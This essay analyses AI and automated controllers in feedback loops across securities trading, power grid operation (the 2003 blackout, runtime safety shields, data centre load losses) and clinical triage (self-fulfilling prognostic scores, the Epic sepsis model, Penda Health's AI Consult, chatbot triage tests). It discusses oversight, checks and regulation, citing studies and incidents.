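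In Wang and Saxena's simulations, the Limit Up-Limit Down circuit breaker did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with a false headline. Two measures outside the language model prevented the crashes: an automatic order freeze that took effect without waiting for the model to respond, and a hard limit on losses. None of the 15 published designs they reviewed described such a freeze, and none of the seven with public code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These were academic designs, so commercial systems may have better protection.

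The US market access rule restricts control authority at the broker. A broker must have controls that block duplicate orders, orders with obviously wrong prices or sizes, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker's chief executive must certify these controls every year. The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed. Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied, but their reviews had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

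The EU's MiFID II rules also require a firm to test a trading algorithm before using it, keep the test environment separate from live trading, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Such tests should catch many errors like Knight's. They are less suited to a crash like the one in 2010, because a firm can't put its rivals' programs in its test environment.

Exchanges could instead slow the whole loop by collecting orders for a short interval and executing them together. This removes the advantage of being a few microseconds faster, but prices take longer to reflect news. Aldridge cites a study of Taiwan's stock exchange, which switched from this system to continuous trading in 2020. After the switch, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, but individual investors in smaller stocks lost more money to faster traders.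 Aldridge works for a company developing a competing market design, but other researchers conducted the study.

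## Grid control: from demand forecasts to automatic switching

A power grid can't be paused the way an exchange can halt trading for five seconds, because generators have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at every moment. A line that carries too much current heats up, sags and may fail. The controlled process is the whole network of generators, lines and customers. Utilities and researchers have put AI at several points in the loops that keep this network running, or tested it there in simulation. The time available to correct a mistake ranges from hours at some of these points to a fraction of a second at others. The times below are rough.

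| Use | What it changes | Time to correct a mistake | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast for the next day | Which generators will run | Hours | Forecasters and control-room staff, who can buy extra power |
| Recommendation to a control-room operator | What the operator does next | Minutes | The operator, who can refuse it |
| Automatic switching | Which lines carry the current | Seconds to minutes after the switch | A programmed check beforehand, the operator afterwards |
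| Local protection | Whether one line or machine stays connected | About a tenth of a second | Only other automatic devices |

Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, is adopting a Google weather model to improve its demand forecasts. Its finance chief, quoted in Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, said that a one-degree error can shift demand by about 100 megawatts (MW), and that buying emergency power to cover a shortfall could cost up to $100,000 an hour. But staff can see demand diverge from the forecast during the day and buy the power they need. This would be harder if neighbouring utilities relied on the same weather model, because they would all be short in the same hours and bidding for the same power.

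Recommendations leave less time to catch errors than demand forecasts do. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes tools that advise control-room staff in real time to help them make faster and better-informed decisions. Staff can refuse bad advice, but only if they can tell from another source that it is bad.

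### Operators without alarms

On August 14, 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, had time to prevent a blackout but did not know that one was developing. According to the US-Canadian task force that investigated, a software bug silenced the control room's alarms at 2:14 p.m. The operators relied on these alarms to learn that a line had failed, so without them the grid appeared to be operating normally. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Another line overloaded and disconnected shortly after 4:05, and within minutes the failures spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power.

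Several people could have corrected the operators' picture of the grid. Neighbouring companies phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's staff gave more weight to their own displays. The company's computer staff restarted a failed server without checking with the operators that the alarms worked. The regional coordinator had a tool that estimated the state of the whole network, but it was not working for most of the afternoon. It first gave bad results because it lacked the correct status of one line, and the analyst who fixed it then forgot to turn its automatic updates back on.

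The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 would probably have stopped the failures from spreading. The utility's failure to trim its trees was also a cause, so better feedback would not have prevented the first line failures. But the operators had an hour after the first failure to act.

No AI was involved when FirstEnergy's alarm program stopped. But a model that sorts alarms by importance would have the same place in the control loop, and if it wrongly dismissed an alarm, the operator would also receive no warning. A regular test signal would reveal that an alarm program had stopped, but not that it was running normally and ranking alarms incorrectly.

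### Guidance by level and by type of model

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice sorts uses of AI with the Purdue model, which divides an industrial network into layers from the equipment up to head office.

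| Purdue level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and the devices that move equipment | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
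| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that help with workflows, analysis of exported data |

The table describes established and potential uses and does not rank them by risk. The agencies later say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI may be unreliable and can make up plausible falsehoods. They also advise owners to limit active control by any kind of AI without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them.

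The guidance grades AI by both its position in the control loop and the type of model, but in separate places. The rule on safety decisions depends mostly on the type of model, while the rule on active control depends on control authority and applies to a small predictive model as much as to a language model. Another recommendation changes the AI's position by saying that owners should send data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access back in.

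The Purdue level is only a rough guide to a component's position in the control loop. It shows where the component is in the network, but not how much it can change, how quickly, or how many copies act at once. A demand forecast made on the business network can affect every generator in a region, while a model inside a local controller may affect one transformer. A human in the loop is least practical at Level 1, because many local controllers act faster than a person can read a screen. People therefore have to set limits in advance on what the AI may do there. The agencies recommend safety thresholds and an automatic return to conventional controls when an AI performs badly.

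Singling out language models makes sense for now. Developers usually build some randomness into their output, so the same readings can produce different answers, which makes the models hard to test. Simpler devices already perform the safety functions, and engineers know how to verify them. The case for singling out language models will weaken as they become more reliable. The caution about active control should last longer, because even a very good model can act on a mistake before an operator can notice it.

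Another recommendation is to compare false alarms with real faults. Suppose a model monitors 5,000 devices, of which five are about to fail. It catches all five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The operator gets about 55 alarms, and only one in eleven is real. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error. A model with 99% accuracy could therefore make the control room less safe if the staff can't check that many alarms.

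The guidance is voluntary.

### A fixed check on a learned controller

Automatic switching reroutes current through the network, for example to relieve an overloaded line. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a controller that learned to do this by trial and error in a simulator. At each step the controller could disconnect one line or do nothing. A fixed program, called a shield, checked each proposed action before it took effect.

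The shield works with the loading ratio $\rho_\ell$, which is the load on line $\ell$ divided by that line's limit. If the grid is in state $s_t$ and the controller proposes action $\tilde a_t$, the shield simulates the next state, $f(s_t, \tilde a_t)$, and rejects the action if

$$\max_{\ell}\, \rho_\ell\big(f(s_t, \tilde a_t)\big) > \rho_{\max}.$$

In the implementation, $\rho_{\max}$ was 0.98, and the shield replaced any action it rejected with a do-nothing action. The shield does not depend on how the controller works or what it learned.

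Malik trained the controllers on a small standard test grid with 14 nodes. Each run lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed. In normal conditions, the learned controller kept the grid running for an average of 164 steps without the shield and 188 with it. Actions chosen at random with the shield averaged only 102 steps, so the shield could not make up for the lack of a skilled controller.

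The stress test consisted of 20 runs in which a line was out of service from the start or failed early. One of the controllers tested had two levels, with a learned policy that picked a goal for the grid's layout and a lower layer that carried it out.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line load | Rejected actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
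| Learned, with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

Adding the shield roughly tripled how long the same type of controller survived, which is good evidence that a check outside the model can reduce risk. But the average peak load was still 14% above the limit, so Malik goes too far in describing safety as something the shield enforces whatever the controller does. The shield can block an action that would overload a line, but blocking actions does not help when an outage has already overloaded one.

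The shield contributed little to the two-level controller's perfect score, since it intervened only about once every four runs. Malik does not report how that controller did in the stress test without a shield, so the effects of the two-level design and the shield are hard to separate. Malik also reports no comparison with a controller that always does nothing, which could be a strong competitor when the only alternative is to disconnect a line.

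Malik then tested the controllers, without retraining, on a larger grid with 59 lines. All four versions survived all 200 steps, including the ordinary learned controller with no shield. Its average peak load was 88%, compared with 87% for the two-level controller with a safety filter. This is an encouraging sign that the controllers can transfer between grids, but it does not show that the larger grid needed the protection.

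A shield also needs its own process model. In the experiment, it predicted with the same simulator that represented the grid, so its model was unusually accurate. A shield on a real grid would depend on measurements and a record of which lines are in service. In 2003, the wrong status for a single line was enough to spoil the regional coordinator's estimate of the grid's state. Malik acknowledges that a real deployment would need a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator.

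Checking actions before taking them can slow a controller down. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) tried a faster method on a test grid with 36 substations and 66,978 possible actions. A neural network predicted how risky each action would be, and the controller chose from the 512 with the lowest predicted risk. This took less than one millisecond per step, while simulating the candidates to find the best one took an average of 184. The faster method earned 94.6% as much reward. It also left the grid alone unless a line was close to its limit, which gives a learned controller fewer chances to do damage.

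The time saved matters little for switching, where an operator has seconds or minutes, although an exhaustive search would take much longer on a larger grid. It would matter for protection, where 184 milliseconds is already too slow. However, a second learned model replaces the simulation, and its errors need checking too. An operator could use the neural network to select an action and then simulate only that action.

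### What utilities use and what they record

NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main grids. In November 2024 it published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, which treated AI mainly as support for human operators. ERCOT took a similar position nine months later. NERC's most urgent work since then has concerned AI's electricity use.

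Reporting from late 2026 suggests utilities still use AI mostly for forecasts and advice. On September 17, New York's utility regulator began an audit of how gas, water and electric companies use it (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The known uses include predicting outages and electricity demand, studying drone images of vegetation and finding spare capacity for large customers. But the regulator said the full extent of use was unclear, and ordered the companies to file a complete inventory and their AI policies.

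Even a complete list of uses would not be enough to judge the risk unless it included what each system can change and who checks it. Santee Cooper, for instance, plans to have AI agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but declined to tell Utility Dive which processes. That description could cover an agent that assembles a budget or one that schedules line repairs.

An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities would be unable to trace what information an AI system had used, what it had done or why. This is one person's assessment, but if it is right, a utility could not tell after a bad switching decision whether a sensor was wrong, the model misinterpreted the reading, or the operator overrode good advice, so it would not know what to fix. Utilities also control their AI systems over weeks and months through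 updates and permissions, and they need records of what the systems did as feedback. CISA and its partners recommend logging every input and output with timestamps, and giving the AI an identity in the logs that is distinct from those of staff and ordinary machines.

### Data centres that disconnect together

For a grid operator, a data centre is part of the controlled process. It is a customer whose demand the operator has to match, and that demand can disappear in an instant.

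In July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Dominion's service area, mostly in Virginia, led data centres to drop about 1,500 MW of demand, which grid operators had not expected. Grid protection disconnects a faulty line and then automatically tries to reconnect it, because many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear on their own. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again. According to Power Magazine, many data centres had equipment that counted these dips and, after three within a minute, switched the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 MW dropped off at the third dip and did not return for hours.

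Because supply exceeded demand, the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators had to disconnect equipment that was supporting it. NERC's *Incident Review* classes the fault as normally cleared, meaning the line's protection worked as intended. The counters also worked as their owners had set them. The accident came from two sensible devices that nobody had designed to work together, as with the ferry full of rental cars.

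A counter has a very simple process model. It senses the voltage at one site but has no information about why the voltage dipped or what other sites are doing. It can remove only its own site's demand, which is harmless on an ordinary day. The danger comes from many similar counters responding to the same dips. The test of whether a much simpler program could have caused the same loss is easy to answer here, because these simple counters did cause it.

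The losses have grown since then. PJM, which runs the region's grid, reports another loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, about 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup power after a fault on another 230-kilovolt line, the largest such event PJM has experienced. Wharton (2026), a PJM engineering manager, writes in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* that the likely cause was how the sites respond to voltage dips. If frequency rises in proportion to lost demand, the 2024 figures imply that a loss of this size would raise it by about 0.12 hertz.

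PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the standard allows thirty, so the July event was not close to a blackout. But the grid's automatic controls had to absorb the first jump before people corrected the imbalance. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early. Their owners disagree because disconnecting protects expensive equipment.

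NERC sent grid companies a warning in 2025 and found from their replies that most lacked adequate procedures for these customers. On May 4, 2026, it issued a Level 3 alert, its highest. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that it had seen large drops and swings in demand within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". The alert lists seven actions on how companies model, study, measure and protect against what NERC calls computational loads, which include cryptocurrency mining as well as AI. The alert also applies to companies that have no such customers yet but could receive a request from one, and NERC (2026) wants them to act before it arrives.

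Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* quotes NERC as saying that companies "must implement" the seven actions. But according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NERC alert moves data centers from emerging risks to planning obligations* (2026), the actions are not mandatory standards, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. Companies did have to answer 33 questions about the actions by August 3. The July event came twelve days before that deadline, which is too early to use it to judge the alert.

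NERC has also proposed registering the data centres themselves. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), the draft rule covers sites with at least 20 MW of connected load, including at least 1 MW of computing, that connect at a single point at 60 kilovolts or more. Registration would let the regulator deal directly with the people who choose the counters' settings. But the hazard depends on how many sites act together, and the rule applies its threshold to each site individually. A hundred 15 MW sites could drop as much demand as the data centres did in 2024, and none of them would have to register.

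Some utilities now want data centres to help balance the grid by cutting demand on request, which would make the data centres' software a controller as well. Emerald AI sells software that slows or moves computing jobs when a utility asks. In a UK test, it reduced an AI facility's load by more than a third in under a minute. Silicon Valley Power, a utility that serves 58 data centres, is planning a pilot. In exchange for faster connection and extra capacity, it insists on a breaker that lets the utility cut off a data centre itself. Anuja Ratnayake, who leads this work at the Electric Power Research Institute, told Utility Dive that data centre operators find the breaker hard to accept, and that a gigawatt-scale site going offline all at once would cause other problems for the grid.

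The breaker would protect the utility against a data centre that ignores a request, but using it on a large site would cause the same kind of sudden loss as in July. A gradual reduction is safer for both the grid and the computers, if there is time. If many sites respond to one signal, their responses add up, as those of the pumping stations did. The institute and its partners plan to open a 96 MW data centre in Manassas, Virginia, in late 2026 to test flexible computing on a larger scale. It is about a fortieth of the size of the July loss, so it can show how well one site follows a request, but not what happens when forty sites respond together.

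## Clinical triage: predictions that change the outcomes they predict

A hospital that acts on a prediction about a patient may change what happens to that patient, and if it does, the outcome is a poor test of the prediction. A utility, by contrast, can check a weather forecast the next day, because nothing it does with the forecast changes the weather.

In a typical loop, a score ranks patients by their risk of dying or of developing a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff use the ranking to decide whom to treat, watch closely or send home. Their decisions change the outcomes that the hospital later uses to check the score or retrain the model behind it. The controlled process is the patients' care, and the staff are the controller as long as they are free to disregard the score.

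### How a harmful score can look accurate

Suppose a hospital gives the same treatment to 100 patients with a serious disease. Of the 50 type-A patients, 80% survive, and of the 50 type-B patients, 40% survive. Without treatment, only 10% of type B would survive. The hospital trains a model on its records, and the model correctly predicts 80% survival for type A and 40% for type B. The hospital then decides to treat only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, to spare the others a burdensome treatment that seems unlikely to work.

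| | Treat everyone | Treat only those above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Type-A survivors | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Type-B survivors | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| All survivors | 60 | 45 |
| AUC of the model | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The AUC is a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a random survivor has a higher score than a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. With only two types of patient, it comes to

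$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + P(\text{A} \mid \text{survived}) - P(\text{A} \mid \text{died})\big).$$

When the hospital treats everyone, 40 of the 60 survivors and 10 of the 40 who die are type A, which gives an AUC of 0.71. Under the new policy, 40 of the 45 survivors and 10 of the 55 who die are type A, which gives an AUC of 0.85. Fifteen more people die, but a hospital that monitors the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

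This fits the definition of a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025), in which acting on the model makes a group of patients worse off while the AUC stays the same or rises. The paper's example is palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A medical centre predicts survival from tumour growth rate and reserves treatment for patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped most.

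The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs. If a hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and the model puts stem-cell transplant patients in that group, their survival may fall because they no longer get it. ECMO may later improve enough to save them, but the hospital wouldn't find out because it would have stopped using ECMO on these patients.

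Withholding treatment is sometimes right, because a treatment may be scarce or have severe side effects, but predicted survival is still the wrong basis for choosing whom to treat. Suppose the hospital can treat only 50 patients, and type A would survive at 70% without treatment. If the hospital treats type A, 40 type A patients and 5 type B patients survive, 45 in all. If it treats type B instead, 35 type A patients and 20 type B patients survive, 55 in all. The hospital needs to know how much difference treatment makes to each patient, which the model was not built to predict.

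A more accurate model would not have helped. In the setting van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, whether a policy does harm doesn't depend on how well the model performed on past data. The radiotherapy model uses a single measurement, so it easily passes the test of whether a much simpler program could have caused the same loss. In the paper's numerical experiments, harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved their results only for a case simpler than real hospitals, in which patients fall into two groups and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one.

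### When a falling score is good news

The opposite happens when staff use a score to find high-risk patients and treat them successfully. Suppose 50 high-risk patients die at a rate of 40% without treatment and 50 low-risk patients at 10%. A model flags the high-risk group, staff treat them, and their death rate falls to 12%. Total deaths fall from 25 to 11. But because the two groups now have almost the same outcomes, the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.53, barely better than chance, and a hospital that judged the model by its AUC would switch it off.

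Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is a better warning but still ambiguous. In the first example, the model predicted that 40% of type B would survive, and only 10% did. In the second, the model predicted that 40% of the high-risk group would die, and only 12% did. Both models lost their calibration by changing outcomes, the first for the worse and the second for the better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. A hospital can learn something from the direction of the error, but patients may also be doing better or worse for unrelated reasons.

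The best remedy, they argue, is to randomly give some caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. In the first example, such a trial would compare 60 survivors per hundred with 45, regardless of any change in the AUC.

### Retraining on altered outcomes

Retraining can hide the evidence of harm. If the first hospital retrains its model on the new records, the model will predict 10% survival for type B, and its predictions will match the outcomes again. If the hospital then decides it has been too strict and lowers the cut-off to 30%, the retrained model will still exclude type B patients, whom the original model would have sent back for treatment, so the loop will remain stable in the wrong state.

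In the second hospital, retraining can make the loop oscillate. Suppose staff treat anyone whose predicted risk of death is above 20%. After a year of successful treatment, a model retrained on that year's records predicts a 12% risk for the high-risk group, so staff stop treating them. Their death rate returns to 40%, and the next version flags them again. Training on all the records only delays the problem. With equal numbers of patients each year, the predicted risk is 26% after one year of treatment, 21% after two and 19% after three, so treatment stops after the third year.

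Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem using data from 130,000 critical care admissions (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within the first five days of intensive care. They set each model to flag 90% of the patients who would have the predicted outcome (its sensitivity), then measured its specificity, the share of other patients it left unflagged.

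- When a hospital used a mortality model and then retrained it once, its specificity fell by 9% to 39%.
- When a hospital built a mortality model after it had started using a kidney model, the mortality model's specificity fell by 8% to 15%.
- When a hospital introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The kidney-alert model and the mortality model are coupled through their patients. A nurse who responds to a kidney alert may also prevent a death that the mortality model predicted. Testing either model alone would not reveal this interaction.

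The size of these effects depends on assumptions about how often staff follow a recommendation and how well it works, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. The team simulated only yes-or-no predictions from tabular intensive care data. They found no updating method that worked in every case, and suggested that hospitals may need to record when a model has influenced a patient's care. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* makes the same point about tracking affected patients.

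With such a record, a developer could give less weight to outcomes that a prediction had influenced, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes. This works only if some patients received treatment despite a poor prediction. If a protocol excludes every type-B patient from treatment, the developer has no uninfluenced outcomes to learn from for that group. A hospital could get some by letting doctors make exceptions, or by running the model in some wards without showing doctors its predictions.

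### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals across the United States used a sepsis score from Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic medical records, before outsiders had tested it widely. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an external validation from the University of Michigan's hospital, where they measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

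Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a low AUC after deployment can also mean that staff responded to the alerts and prevented the outcome. The warning is fair for such studies in general, but a model that misses most cases gives staff few chances to prevent them. To decide between the two explanations, we would need to know which alerts staff saw and what they did next.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but a hospital that has already used sepsis alerts will train on outcomes those alerts may have changed.

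Researchers at Michigan reported a second problem in 2024. The model did much better when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay than when they counted only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. On scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, it did about as well as chance. The model's scores apparently reflected the doctors' suspicion, through the tests and treatments they ordered. The model could therefore score well in a validation study and still give the staff little new information. An assessor would have to look at what data the model receives and when it receives them to notice this.

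### From simulated cases to live care

By late 2026, AI systems were far better than individual physicians at diagnosing simulated cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science* in October, that tested the company's MAI-DxO system on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system could ask for more information, order tests and revise its diagnosis, and it was right 83% of the time. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

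This is strong evidence of capability. The test contains a loop, since each answer depends on what the system asked, but the simulated patient doesn't get better or worse, and nobody receives the diagnosis or has to decide whether to overrule it. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

The largest body of evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the notes that clinical officers type during a visit. These officers have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell if it has advice, and a red pop-up for a serious concern. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of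 eyes' to clinicians*, one officer credited the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) shows that much of the work of building AI Consult concerned the loop rather than the model. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to reverse. So the check now runs each time the officer finishes a section of the notes. In an early version, acknowledging one red alert triggered another check, which could produce another red alert about a section the officer was still writing. Once many clinics were using the tool, simultaneous requests slowed it so much that the advice came too late, and engineers had to cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda used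 GPT-4o because it was fast, although reasoning models were better at difficult medical questions.

In the first month, officers who could see the red alerts resolved only slightly more of the problems than officers for whom the tool ran silently. Penda then added coaching, recognised good performers and told officers how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell substantially. Across the whole study of about 40,000 visits, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

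Reviewers judged errors from the written notes, which the tool helped officers improve, so these results may partly reflect better notes rather than fewer errors. The measure of unresolved alerts is also partly circular, since the tool determines when an alert is resolved, and an officer could learn to clear alerts by changing the wording.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial published in June 2026 by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed about 9,300 visits. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The plausible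 range ran from 13 fewer failures per thousand patients to one more. The notes were again clearly better with AI, and reviewers found no serious harm caused by the tool.

So the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Most patients recover from minor illnesses anyway, which leaves any tool little room to improve on a 2% failure rate. The trial also tested a model that is now old. But the officers' behaviour suggests that a better model would not have been enough. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92%. Officers fully followed 19.5% of the alerts and partly followed 57%. The experts considered the officer's decision justified in only 28% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

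An older diagnostic program gave a similar result in Swiss emergency departments. Hautz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned periods when doctors could or could not consult the program, and doctors were free to ignore its suggestions. About 18% of patients had a later event that indicated a possible diagnostic problem, whether or not the program was available.

### Advice that goes straight to the patient

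*CARE-Bench* (2026) quotes a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41%, or about one in eight US adults, said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The patient who receives the advice is the only person who can overrule it, and usually lacks the training to know when they should. If the patient stays at home and gets worse, the chatbot may never receive that information.

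*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the tool recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 65% of cases that needed only monitoring at home, though it sent none of these to an emergency department. In borderline cases, reassurance from friends or family raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%.

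The 52% figure for missed emergencies attracted a lot of attention, but it comes from only four cases, two of asthma and two of a diabetic emergency, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such errors in 128 responses on stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies. The test also required the tool to answer with one of four letters and prohibited follow-up questions.

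The required format mattered a great deal. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four emergencies to six other models. The models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format and 50% when they answered freely in a patient's everyday language. All the free-text errors were advice to see someone the same day, which counts as too slow on the scale. The effect was reversed in a separate asthma case, where three models chose the emergency option in 0 to 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but in every run when they could write freely.

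Other tests found lower rates. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, about 6%. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 test on respiratory questions, three chatbots under-triaged between 5% and 13% of cases overall and between 8% and 22% of high-risk ones. Results across these tests vary too widely to give a single error rate for chatbots. All the tests gave the model a clear written case, so they measured its first response and not what a worried person would do with it.

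*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on medical scenarios, both alone and with members of the public using them. Alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases and the right level of care in 56%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and the right level of care in less than 45%, no better than people without them. The models were older, and newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing details. But the drop from 95% to below 35% measures the difference between a model's capability and what its users get from it.

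Overly cautious advice can also cause harm. *CARE-Bench* notes that crowded emergency departments are associated with delays and worse outcomes, so a chatbot that sends too many people to hospital could harm patients who never used it. Because millions of people use the same few models, one update could change demand at many hospitals at once.

### Over-reliance and loss of skill

The officers in Kenya mostly relied on the AI too little, but clinicians can also rely on it too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A hospital that counts the radiologist as an independent check on the AI would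 overestimate its protection.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a radiologist working alone is wrong in 20%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of cases. But if the radiologist accepts 80% of the AI's wrong suggestions, both are wrong in 4% of cases, and the radiologist catches only a fifth of the AI's errors.

Relying on AI can also weaken the skills doctors need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find polyps. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, doctors became less able to find adenomas without the AI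 as the clinics came to depend on it.

Under-reliance and over-reliance need different remedies. Coaching and incentives raised the use of good advice at Penda, but they would also raise the use of bad advice if the model got worse. In Agweyu and colleagues' review, experts judged 4% of the red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A clinic that rewards staff for following alerts therefore also needs to reward them for catching bad ones, for example by checking how they respond to a few known errors.

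### What US rules require after release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software partly by its position in the control loop. Under a 2016 law, software is not a medical device if it gives recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them and it meets other conditions, such as not analysing medical images. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of this exemption, including for software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption doesn't cover software that makes recommendations to patients. The EU's AI Act also takes use into account, and lists emergency patient triage as high-risk.

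The American exemption makes sense if the professional actually reviews the advice. But the legal test is whether a clinician can check the basis of a recommendation, and the mammography experiment suggests that many won't catch the errors. Software that qualifies for the exemption is also outside the FDA's device rules on updates and monitoring.

For software that does count as a device, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes, including retraining, without a new application. This is a sensible way to keep a model up to date. But if the plan's test is whether the new version predicts outcomes better, the retrained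 model in the first hospital would pass.

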